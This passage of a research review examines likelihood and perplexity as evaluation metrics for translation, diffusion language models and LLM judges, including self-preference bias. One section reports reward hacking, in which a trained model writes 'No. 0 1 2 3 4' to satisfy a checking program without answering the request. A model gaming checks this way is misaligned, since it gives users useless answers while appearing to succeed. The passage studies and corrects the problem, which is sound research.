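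In translation, probability seems only weakly related to quality unless the model is trained to strengthen the relation. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) reports that searching for the most probable translation often gives poor results, even with models specialised for translation. It therefore trains the model to increase the Pearson correlation between the likelihoods of its translations and their quality. After this training, likelihood came close to some of the best reference-free metrics, such as CometKiwi, and surpassed some of them. The UvA-MT entry in the 2025 WMT competition, which did relatively well within each source, also used a calibrated model. Training can thus make likelihood a good guide to quality, but the training requires a separate measure of quality.

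Probability can also fail to identify correct answers when a problem has several routes to a solution. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* sorted 100 answers to one mathematics problem into ten groups by meaning. Twenty-two of the answers were correct. Nine groups contained a correct answer, but each group's most probable answer was correct in only five of them.

### Comparing systems

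Systems can differ in average probability because of their style. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, collected 1,389 very short stories from two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. They measured how predictable each family's stories were under the other family's base model.

| Training stage of the writer | OLMo-2, change from base | Zephyr, change from base |
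|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After learning from preferences | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| Final stage | −7.7% | (same model as above) |

The figures are changes in average negative log-probability per token, so a larger drop means more predictable stories. For Zephyr, the first stage of tuning reduced perplexity from 8.2 to 4.9.

A likelihood score would rank every tuned model above its base model. That order may well be right, but these figures can't confirm it because they measure only predictability. The score would also rank models trained only to imitate examples slightly above those then trained on preferences, although preference training is meant to produce answers that people like better.

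Zhang and colleagues' formula offers one explanation for why tuned models write more predictably. If the reward includes a bonus for familiar text, ideal tuning raises the base model's probabilities to a power:

p_tuned(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two replies are equally useful, and the base model makes one twice as probable as the other. With γ = 3, the tuned model makes it eight times as probable as the other. Tuning therefore makes the output more predictable on average without making it more useful.

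The decoding method can affect how people rate generated text as much as the model does. In Garcés Arias's study, people gave the same Qwen model's text an average rating of 2.69 with nucleus sampling and 2.00 with beam search, which is designed to find probable text. Beam search had the lowest rating of the five methods. The human continuations averaged 3.26.

### Judging text that is already good

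Likelihood is least informative when all the candidates are good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts and had 25 people rate every response. They compared the average ratings with perplexity under 56 language models. The correlation dropped markedly when they removed the responses with unusually high or low ratings, and it also dropped when they kept only the responses that raters disagreed about most.

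Reward models and models that gave verdicts had the same problem, so it isn't specific to likelihood. Some of the drop in correlation is also statistical, because random errors in the ratings and scores matter more when candidates differ less in quality. This lowers the correlation of almost any metric. But a user choosing between two good systems has to compare candidates that differ this little.

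Open-ended prompts add another difficulty, because a model can give very different probabilities to equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. An evaluator that also assigns high probability to these answers would probably give a fresh metaphor a lower score, whatever readers thought of it.

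Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. If an evaluator assigned that answer a probability of 0.5 and "Nairobi, Kenya" 0.001, the two log-probabilities would differ by 6.2, even though both answers are equally good.

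## What the score rewards when systems are compared or tuned by it

Developers usually average the scores of a system's outputs, compare the average with another system's, and keep the changes that raise it. Using the score this way violates the fifth assumption, that nobody wrote, selected or tuned the candidates to obtain a high score.

### A metric that needs only the source is also a generator

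A text generator combines a function that scores possible outputs for an input with a search procedure that looks for the highest-scoring output. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that a reference-free metric is the same kind of function. Adding a search procedure turns the metric into a generator that, by definition, no other system can beat on that metric, so the ideal system is known before any systems are compared. Reference-based metrics differ because they also depend on a reference text that the system doesn't have when it generates its output.

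A likelihood score comes from a model that can also generate text. The source-only version of Prism, which Deutsch and colleagues call Prism-src, scores translations with a translation model. Using that same model to translate with beam search approximately finds the translation with the highest Prism-src score.

Other metrics have no such built-in search, so Deutsch and colleagues used simple substitutes. For COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET, they had Facebook's 2019 translation system produce a list of good candidates and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. QuestEval grades a summary by checking whether questions drawn from the article and the summary have the same answers in both. For this metric, they built summaries from the article's own sentences, each time adding the one that raised the score most.

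These procedures beat every competing system on the metric they targeted, in all the language pairs tested and on both summarisation datasets. For German to English, the best COMET-QE score in the 2019 WMT competition was 0.347, and choosing from the list achieved 0.478. But quality didn't rise to match, as the translations that beat every competing system on Prism-src were only average according to the reference-based metric BLEURT. The summaries built for QuestEval were among the worst in REALSumm according to ROUGE.

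One of the German sentences says that a man isn't ill and only has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat, and Prism's model translated the phrase as "he has only one powerful cat". This translation scored −0.4, while the human translation scored −1.6. Those averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.20. In another sentence, the model translated a German idiom for using every available means as a defence "with man and mouse". That translation scored −0.4, while the human version scored −4.8.

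Prism's model can't penalise these mistakes because it would make them itself. Searching for high scores makes the problem worse, because keeping the top scorers from many possible translations tends to select those whose scores are too high.

Human translations scored poorly on Prism-src even against systems that were not optimized for it. For German to English, only one competing system scored below the human references. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because Prism's model was trained on the same kind of data as the systems it scored. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, perhaps because the human ratings in its training data also covered human translations.

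They also treated each metric's best output as a reference and used BERTScore to measure how closely every system's translations resembled it. Across systems, this resemblance had an average Pearson correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE scores. Grading systems with Prism-src is thus roughly the same as measuring how closely their translations resemble Prism's, so a translation that improves on Prism's loses points for differing from it.

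Deutsch and colleagues conclude that researchers should use reference-free metrics to diagnose how a system behaves, not to measure progress. If references are missing, they recommend paying people to write some. They accept that a reference adds little when judging fluency, and there they suggest reporting perplexity as a measure of how likely the text is under a particular model, without treating a lower value as a goal.

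The equivalence alone doesn't justify this advice. A person who rates translations by looking only at the source also scores an output from an input, but if that person never made a mistake, the ideal system under those ratings would be a perfect translator. The harm comes from the metric's errors and how easily a search can find them. Likelihood scores are especially exposed to the second problem because the evaluating model can itself be used to search for high-scoring outputs.

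The experimental evidence is also incomplete because nobody rated the optimised outputs. The metrics used in place of human raters compare texts with a reference, so they may undervalue a good translation that is worded differently. Deutsch and colleagues cite Agrawal and colleagues (2021), who found no sign that Prism ranked systems too high when their translations resembled its own, but reply that the bias exists even if it had not yet distorted the rankings.

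### Why a system's average score improves when its output varies less

The average score of a whole system has a further weakness, which Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain with a short derivation. Let G(y) be the probability that the system produces text y, and R(y) the probability that the evaluator assigns to it. The average negative log-probability of the system's texts is

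−∑ G(y) log R(y) = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

The first term is the system's entropy, H(G) = −∑ G(y) log G(y), which is high if its texts vary a lot. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(G‖R) = ∑ G(y) log [G(y)/R(y)], which measures how far the system's probabilities are from the evaluator's and is zero only if the two are identical. Adding the terms cancels log G(y) and leaves the left-hand side.

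A lower total counts as better, so a system can improve its score by becoming more like the evaluator or by producing less varied text. The total alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

Suppose that only two texts are possible and the evaluator gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| System | Share of first text | H(G) | KL(G‖R) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the evaluator | 60% | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
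| Less varied | 80% | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.592 |
| Always the first text | 100% | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

The exact copy of the evaluator has the worst score of the three, and the system that repeats one text has the best. With any number of texts, no system can score better than one that always produces the evaluator's most probable text, because the score is a weighted average of the values −log R(y), and an average can't be lower than its smallest value.

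Validation perplexity, which developers use to compare models on human-written text, does not have this problem. If P(y) is the probability that people write text y, the corresponding total is H(P) + KL(P‖G). The first term is the same for every model, so models differ only in the second. If people write the two texts 60% and 40% of the time, a model that produces only the first gives the second a probability of zero, so its validation perplexity is infinite, even though it gets the best possible reference-free score.

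How much this matters depends on the task. A reader needs only one good translation of a sentence, so a translation system can always give the same one. The formula then applies to each source separately, and the ideal system gives the evaluator's most probable translation of each sentence, which Deutsch and colleagues approximated with beam search. But a system meant to write many different stories or web pages has failed if it always writes the same one.

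Franca and Tong note that any score that averages grades for individual texts has this weakness. A system could also maximise its average human rating by repeating its best text, though that text would at least have to be good.

### Generative perplexity and diffusion language models

Researchers who work on diffusion language models rely heavily on generative perplexity. These models start with a fully masked or random sequence and revise many positions at once over a series of steps, so they can in principle write faster than left-to-right models. The same final text can arise through many different series of drafts, and its probability is the sum over all of them. The number of possible series grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of steps, so nobody can compute the exact validation perplexity.

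For some diffusion models, researchers can compute a bound on the likelihood instead of its exact value. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOL* that the gap between the bound and the true value differs between model families, so a better bound does not necessarily mean a better model. Researchers commonly use generative perplexity as a substitute, usually with GPT-2 Large as the evaluator.

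To show how little this requires, Franca and Tong wrote four programs that involve no training and never consult the evaluator. They use only counts of common tokens and phrases:

- **Top-k** draws every token independently from the k most common ones.
- **Mirror-k** does the same for the first half of the text, then copies that half.
- **Periodic-k** lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is long enough. Its output is always the same.
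- **Phrase bank-m** strings together five-token phrases drawn from the m most common ones.

They compared these programs with trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using texts of 1,024 tokens. In the table, Self-BLEU measures the overlap between samples from one system. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones, with 1 as the best value. The last column averages each system's rank on MAUVE and five similar measures.

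| Source of the texts | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 | n/a |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 | 12.00 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 15.08 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 | 4.00 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 | 2.58 |
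| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 13.17 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 | 13.50 |
| RePlaid (diffusion) | 70.6 | 5.52 | 0.048 | 0.871 | 2.83 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 | 15.58 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 | 5.08 |

Periodic-400 outputs a meaningless string that begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", yet it has a lower perplexity than Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. On LM1B, a collection of shorter texts, Periodic-64 scored 29.4, lower than both the best trained model (72.1) and real text (56.9).

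Repetition probably explains most of this. The text repeats the list of 400 tokens about two and a half times, and after the first pass the evaluator can predict the rest by copying. If every later token had a probability of 1, an overall perplexity of 19.6 would mean a perplexity of about 2,000 for the first 400 tokens, which is believable for gibberish.

Researchers usually report unigram entropy alongside perplexity to catch repetitive text. But a text that uses 400 tokens almost equally often has an entropy close to ln 400, or 5.99. Periodic-400 therefore appears more varied than real web pages, and it would easily pass *RangeSWA*'s minimum of 5. Counting repeated four-word sequences should expose the repeated list. Neither check would detect a system that returned the same well-written article every time, because both are computed within a single text. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced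 an increasing share of their samples with copies of one text, the unigram entropy stayed the same and the generative perplexity improved.

Detecting that kind of collapse requires comparing samples. Position-wise entropy measures how much the token at each position varies from one sample to the next, so it is zero for Periodic-400. It does not detect the collapse in Mirror-5000, where every position varies between samples but the second half of each sample copies the first. Self-BLEU does not detect it either, because it is nearly the same for Mirror-5000 as for real text. Measuring H(G) directly and subtracting it would correct the score, but Franca and Tong explain that this would take far more samples than any benchmark can generate.

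MAUVE and similar measures compare whole collections of texts. MAUVE embeds each text, clusters the real and generated texts together, and compares how the two collections are spread over the clusters. All four untrained programs scored 0.010 or less. The ranking of the trained models also changed. CoBit-M, which had the best generative perplexity among them, came last of the 12 on average across the six measures, while RePlaid and MDLM came second and fourth despite perplexities of 70.6 and 110.5.

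With more refinement steps, text from CoBit-M and another diffusion model, ELF-B, fell below real text in perplexity but moved further from it on energy distance, one of the six measures. CoBit-M's samples became more alike, and ELF-B's repeated more tokens within each text. A developer who chose the number of steps to minimize generative perplexity would have made both models worse at imitating web text.

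Measures that compare collections of texts also have faults. Changing the embedding model moved ELF-M, a larger version of ELF-B, from second place to ninth. Kornhardt and colleagues found that MAUVE's value depends on the numbers of samples and clusters, and that it can miss random tokens inserted near the start of the texts.

Franca and Tong prefer language-model judges to generative perplexity for evaluating individual samples. Nine people compared the first 35 words of texts from the 12 trained models and from real pages, and the researchers kept 300 of these comparisons. Across the 12 models, ratings from their preferred judge, Nemotron, had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. Based on their published figures, the correlation for generative perplexity is almost the same, 0.66, when lower perplexity counts as better. Excluding CoBit-M raises the perplexity correlation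 to 0.89.

So generative perplexity was a fair guide to the quality of short passages from ordinary trained models, although a few dozen comparisons per model support only a rough ranking. People also rated Plaid and ELF-M above real web pages, which suggests that readers can learn little about a 1,024-token text from 35 words of it. Three of the four judges placed every untrained program below every trained model, which was the judges' one clear advantage.

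### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

Deutsch and colleagues' advice covers every reference-free metric, including those trained on human ratings and those that ask a model to judge the text. The main counterargument is that some of these metrics now agree with human judgments as well as reference-based metrics do. Deutsch and colleagues mention that this had happened in parts of the 2021 WMT competition.

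The 2025 results that Lavie and colleagues report support this reply for ranking systems but not for judging segments. The table covers the language pairs that have references. Its two columns use different accuracy measures, so values cannot be compared across columns.

| Metric | Uses a reference? | Ranking systems | Judging segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted for a rating | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
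| TASER, based on OpenAI's o3 | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER, based on OpenAI's o3 | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1, which compares embeddings | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| MetricX-25, trained on ratings | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, trained on ratings | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMET22, trained on ratings | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi22, trained on ratings | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

TASER and MetricX-25 did worse without the reference. The reference-free metrics that came close to the top were large general models giving verdicts, rather than metrics trained on ratings. The competition's likelihood score, UvA-MT, ranked systems less accurately than all of these metrics.

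In 2026 the prompted models moved ahead. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, reprints the organisers' results for eight directions. Averaged over systems and segments, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.828, both without references. The best-known reference-based metrics were far behind. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, scored 0.746, and COMET22 scored 0.736. COMETKiwi22 scored 0.575. Gemini also led these metrics on segments, where matching metrics had come first a year earlier.

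The years are hard to compare because the organisers used a different measure for segments, and because the post-edited or synthetic references that WMT planned for 2026 may have put reference-based metrics at a disadvantage. The table in *Hy-MT3* contains no likelihood score.

Human references are no longer a reliable standard of quality either. In 2025, human raters ranked the professional reference between 9th and 11th of 19 entries for English to Russian, and about as low for two other language pairs. The reference-based metric YiSi-1 was 0.163 less accurate at ranking systems for those three pairs than for the five in which the reference came first, while several reference-free metrics were 0.11 to 0.20 more accurate. Deutsch and colleagues treated scoring machine output above human translations as a fault in a metric, but in some languages that order is now correct.

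Their warning about optimisation has held up better. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system ranking using only translation systems that developers were unlikely to have tuned on metrics, mostly general language models and public translation services. Accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET22 and from 0.681 to 0.747 for the reference-free MetricX-25, but hardly changed for GPT-4.1 and YiSi-1. Apparently, COMET and its relatives had been scoring tuned systems higher than their quality deserved. This affected COMET22 even though it uses references. UvA-MT's accuracy fell from 0.466 to 0.374, so tuned systems can't explain its poor result.

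Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. Using a metric to choose among finished translations creates the same problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that pick their outputs by minimum Bayes risk decoding or by quality estimation, as Deutsch and colleagues did with COMET-QE. The official ranking, based on human ratings, later replaced the automatic one.

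### Likelihood as a training reward

Training a system on a score optimises the score more thoroughly than choosing among finished texts does. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), which studies models that learn from their own answers, proves a result for a simple case. The model answers a question several times and is rewarded whenever it gives its most frequent answer. An answer's frequency estimates its probability under the model, so this amounts to rewarding likelihood. As training continues, the probability of the model's top answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is correct, which is the same collapse as in the two-text example.

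Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested a likelihood reward on real requests as they tried to repair another faulty reward. Developers often train models to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a requirement to include exactly five numbers, but the program doesn't check whether the answer is useful. When Yoon's team added such a requirement to a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro had answered well, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check.

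Yoon and colleagues identify what the reward is missing by applying Bayes' rule as it was applied to GPTScore's instructions, with the constraint in place of the instruction. An ideal answer should make the constraint probable and be probable given the request alone. The checking program stands in for the first probability, but the usual reward leaves out the second, which does contain useful information. In all three pairs of published OLMo 3 models they compared, the version trained with checking programs satisfied more constraints, but its answers were worse and less probable given the request.

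The natural fix is to add the answer's average log-probability to the reward. When Yoon and colleagues did so, that average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so perplexity fell from about 4.5 to 2.0. But quality, which a language model rated from 1 to 10, dropped from 3.98 to 1.91. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 71.3% to 17.7%. Training had exploited the weakness of averaged log-probabilities that Wang and colleagues demonstrated by repeating the ends of texts.

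Their solution, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within limits. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, both computed from the request alone, set the lower and upper limits. An answer below the lower limit gets only the checking program's reward. An answer between the limits also gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. An answer above the upper limit gets no reward.

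Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −1.0, and three answers satisfy every constraint, which is worth 1 point. The answer at −1.8 gets 1, the one at −1.2 gets 1.1, and the one at −0.7 gets 0. A plain likelihood reward would have favoured the answer at −0.7. Like the entropy hypothesis, this method treats overly predictable text as suspect.

Yoon and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in five configurations. These are the averages:

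| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Checking program only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept the quality of the answers but lost more than half of the improvement in satisfying constraints. Some of that lost improvement was probably worthless, since an answer can satisfy a constraint without addressing the request. On three other benchmarks, which grade answers against written criteria, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checking program alone did so in 14.

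Perplexity can also mislead developers when it isn't the reward. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes training the diffusion model ELF directly to write about a chosen topic. Perplexity fell as the samples degenerated into a few repeated tokens. Unigram entropy also fell, so the usual entropy check would have caught the problem in this case.

Developers can also change the evaluator so that its probabilities follow quality more closely, instead of limiting the reward. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* does this by training on only 2,000 examples for each translation direction. The model's translations then improve substantially, even if it was already a specialised translation model. Because the metric is also the generator, searching for a high score now leads to better translations.

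## Whether evaluators favour their own and similar models

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It violates the fourth assumption, that the evaluator is impartial between the systems that produced the candidates. A likelihood score is by definition higher for text that resembles the evaluator's own output. A verdict score doesn't include the candidate's probability, so only experiments can show whether it is too high for predictable text.

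### Likelihood scores

In Franca and Tong's formula for generative perplexity, the average scores of systems with equally varied output depend only on how closely each system matches the evaluator, so the evaluator itself scores best among them.

In the earlier example, the evaluator gives two possible texts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an exact copy of the evaluator scores 0.673 (lower is better). A rival that produces the second text 60% of the time has equally varied output but scores 0.754. Its score would be the same even if readers much preferred the second text.

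In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2024) looked for this advantage in summarisation. They used models from six families (BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, Flan-T5 and Cohere) both to write summaries and to score them. Twenty likelihood evaluators, which differed in size and training, scored summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, first given the article and then given a human reference. The experiment also covered 500 XSUM articles.

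Evaluators tended to give their highest scores to summaries from the model they were built on. The pattern was clearer without references, and clearer still when the summariser and the evaluator had the same size and fine-tuning. The study doesn't show how large the advantage was, because it rescaled each evaluator's scores so that the lowest-scoring summariser got 0 and the highest got 1. A model can therefore get 1 from its own evaluator however small its lead.

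Shared training data could matter more than a shared model. T5 evaluators fine-tuned on XSUM scored summaries from BART models fine-tuned on XSUM higher than those from ordinary T5 models, even for CNN/DailyMail articles. Using a different model as the evaluator therefore does not guarantee that it is independent of the model that wrote the candidate.

Length accounts for part of the pattern. Most BARTScore and GPTScore evaluators gave longer summaries higher scores, and several BART models wrote long ones. Quality is a less likely explanation. On SummEval, people rated BART's and T5's summaries almost equally (4.57 and 4.52 out of 5), yet BART's did better under BARTScore and GPTScore evaluators than under T5 evaluators. This comparison is limited because Liu, Moosavi and Lin had human ratings for only a few of their models.

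### Early evidence on verdict scores

Zhang and colleagues modelled human ratings and found that people also seem to favour familiar text. For a verdict score, the question is whether the evaluator favours such text more than people do.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, call this excess "likelihood bias". They put the human and evaluator ratings on the same scale, subtracted the human rating from the evaluator's for each text, and computed the Spearman correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability. A positive value means the evaluator overrates probable texts and underrates improbable ones.

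They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B on descriptions of structured data and on grammar corrections. Both evaluators were biased on every aspect. For the data descriptions, the bias was strongest for relevance to the data (0.43 and 0.28) and weaker for fluency (0.26 and 0.20), which makes sense because probability is a better guide to fluency than to relevance. This fits the grammar corrections less well, because GPT-3.5's highest value on either task, 0.46, was for grammar. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used Llama 2's. The GPT-3.5 results therefore show a bias towards text that is probable under Llama 2, not under GPT-3.5 itself.

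To reduce the bias, they replaced the eight randomly chosen rated examples in the prompt with texts on which the evaluator had shown the most bias, along with their human ratings.

| Task and evaluator | Bias, random examples | Bias, chosen examples | Agreement with people, random | Agreement with people, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data-to-text, Llama 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
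| Grammar, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar, Llama 2 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

All the changes were improvements, but only the rise from 0.48 to 0.58 was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The two reductions in bias for data-to-text narrowly missed it. Most of the bias in GPT-3.5, the more biased evaluator, remained.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found a similar bias on SummEval. They grouped the summaries by rating and computed each group's average perplexity under text-davinci-003. The table shows the results for coherence.

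| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Their articles, GPT-4's groups | Their articles, experts' groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

As ratings rose, perplexity fell much more steeply for GPT-4 than for the experts. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles, while the experts did not. The result for articles is more troubling, because an article's predictability has nothing to do with how well someone summarised it. However, the average perplexity at each rating depends partly on how often each rater used that rating. For factual consistency, the experts gave mostly 4s and 5s while GPT-4 often gave lower ratings, so its 5s were a more select group.

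In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) connected this bias to self-preference. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which users chose between two models' replies, and had eight of the models judge pairs that included their own replies. They measured self-preference by taking the share of cases in which the evaluator agreed with users who preferred its reply, and subtracting the share in which it agreed with users who preferred the other reply.

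GPT-4 had the highest value. It agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 users who preferred its reply (94.5%) but with only 118 of the 278 who preferred the other reply (42.5%), a difference of 0.52. Three weaker models had negative values, which would mean they undervalued their own replies.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity, which they could do only for the six open models. Four of these favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the preference was about the same whether or not one of the replies was the evaluator's own. This suggests that self-preference is a side effect of overrating predictable text, since an evaluator's own text is usually predictable to it.

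### The quality confound

Measuring bias by agreement with human votes can make an unbiased evaluator look biased when one model is much stronger than the other. Suppose a strong model's reply is better in 90% of pairs. Users pick the better reply 85% of the time, an unbiased evaluator picks it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The evaluator then agrees with 88% of votes for the strong model but only 41% of votes against it, because most votes against it are mistakes. The measure would be 0.48 even without self-preference. The same effect gives weak models negative values.

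The quality confound applies here because a stronger model's text may be both better and more predictable to that model, so a high rating for its own text can be correct. Errors in human ratings also make people seem less responsive to predictability than they are, which could exaggerate the bias in all three studies above.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem in a formula. The probability that an evaluator prefers its own reply is σ(δ + b), where δ is the real difference in quality, b is the bias, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Their measure subtracts σ(δ), the preference of an unbiased evaluator:

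bias score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

They estimated the second term with "gold" verdicts, combined from three other language models. When Qwen2.5 72B judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while Llama gave it 50.0%. The gold verdicts gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers, even though it scored them higher than Llama did.

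The gold verdicts agreed with human choices on 74% of 100 pairs. They come from language models, so they may share the evaluator's bias towards predictable text, and subtracting them would then hide that bias. The bias score also depends on how close the contest is. With b = 0.3, it is 5.5 points when δ = 1 but 1.2 points when δ = 3.

Evaluators of different sizes are also hard to compare because they differ in how well they can judge. The bias score was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion, both judged against Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller model probably deserved very few wins, but choosing at random would give it about half, so most of its apparent self-preference may be an inability to judge.

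*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests this explanation on cases where the evaluator's own answer was wrong or worse. It compares how often the evaluator prefers that answer with how often it prefers a similarly bad answer from another model of comparable ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. On average, the evaluator's uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured without this baseline. With the baseline, half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant, but a smaller bias remained.

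### Evaluators from the same family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied favouritism between related models without having any model judge its own text. Evaluators from four families compared replies to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Each comparison divided one point between the two replies. The table shows the average points per comparison.

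| Family | From its own family's evaluator | From the other three evaluators | Given by its evaluator to other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 |

Comparing the first two columns holds the candidates' family fixed and changes only the evaluator. By this test, all four families favoured their own models, by 3.4 to 8.4 points out of 100 and 6.7 on average. That is large next to the typical gap of 1.1 points between neighbours in the top ten of one popular leaderboard. Comparing the first column with the last is less reliable because the result is closely tied to ability, with a correlation of 0.95 across the four families. It makes Qwen, the strongest family, look very biased and Yi, the weakest, look unbiased.

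The evaluators gave text from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for text from other families. These values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25. In a regression with controls for quality and length, belonging to the same family as the evaluator had a coefficient of 0.299, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.35. Adding the difference in log-probability to the regression reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12.

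Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the effect. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons, and a third factor could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the evaluator. They propose an experiment that varies predictability while keeping quality the same.

As an independent check on quality, two annotators judged pairs of replies without knowing which model had written each one. They agreed on a verdict for 266 pairs. Adding those verdicts to the regression, for the 248 pairs with complete data, barely changed the family coefficient (0.370 before, 0.382 after). However, the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they judged, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

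### Self-preference at similar predictability

If predictability fully explained self-preference, evaluators would treat their own and other models' texts alike when the texts were equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, so they needed no human quality labels. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the evaluator predicted whether a piece of code would pass each test.

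The researchers measured how often each evaluator marked failed tests as passed, and divided the rate for its own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was above 1 for most of the 12 evaluators and reached 20.15 for GPT-5. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, so the researchers also compared code within four groups, each containing code that was about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio ranged from 7 to 15 in three of the groups and was 0 in the group that was easiest to judge.

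For the nine open-weight evaluators, Pombal and colleagues also sorted the outputs by perplexity under each evaluator. Within the most predictable quarter, the combined ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so evaluators were still about 1.5 times as likely to miss a failure in their own code. The ratio was only 1.03 on HealthBench, which contains medical conversations and more subjective criteria. HealthBench's correct answers came from a majority vote of five language models, a weaker standard than running code.

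A quarter of the outputs is a wide group, and the evaluator's own texts may still have been more predictable than the others in it. The LiveCodeBench result is therefore good evidence that perplexity isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't measure how much perplexity leaves unexplained. Another possible cause is self-recognition. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that evaluators correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they did not recognise.

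### A test with identical wording

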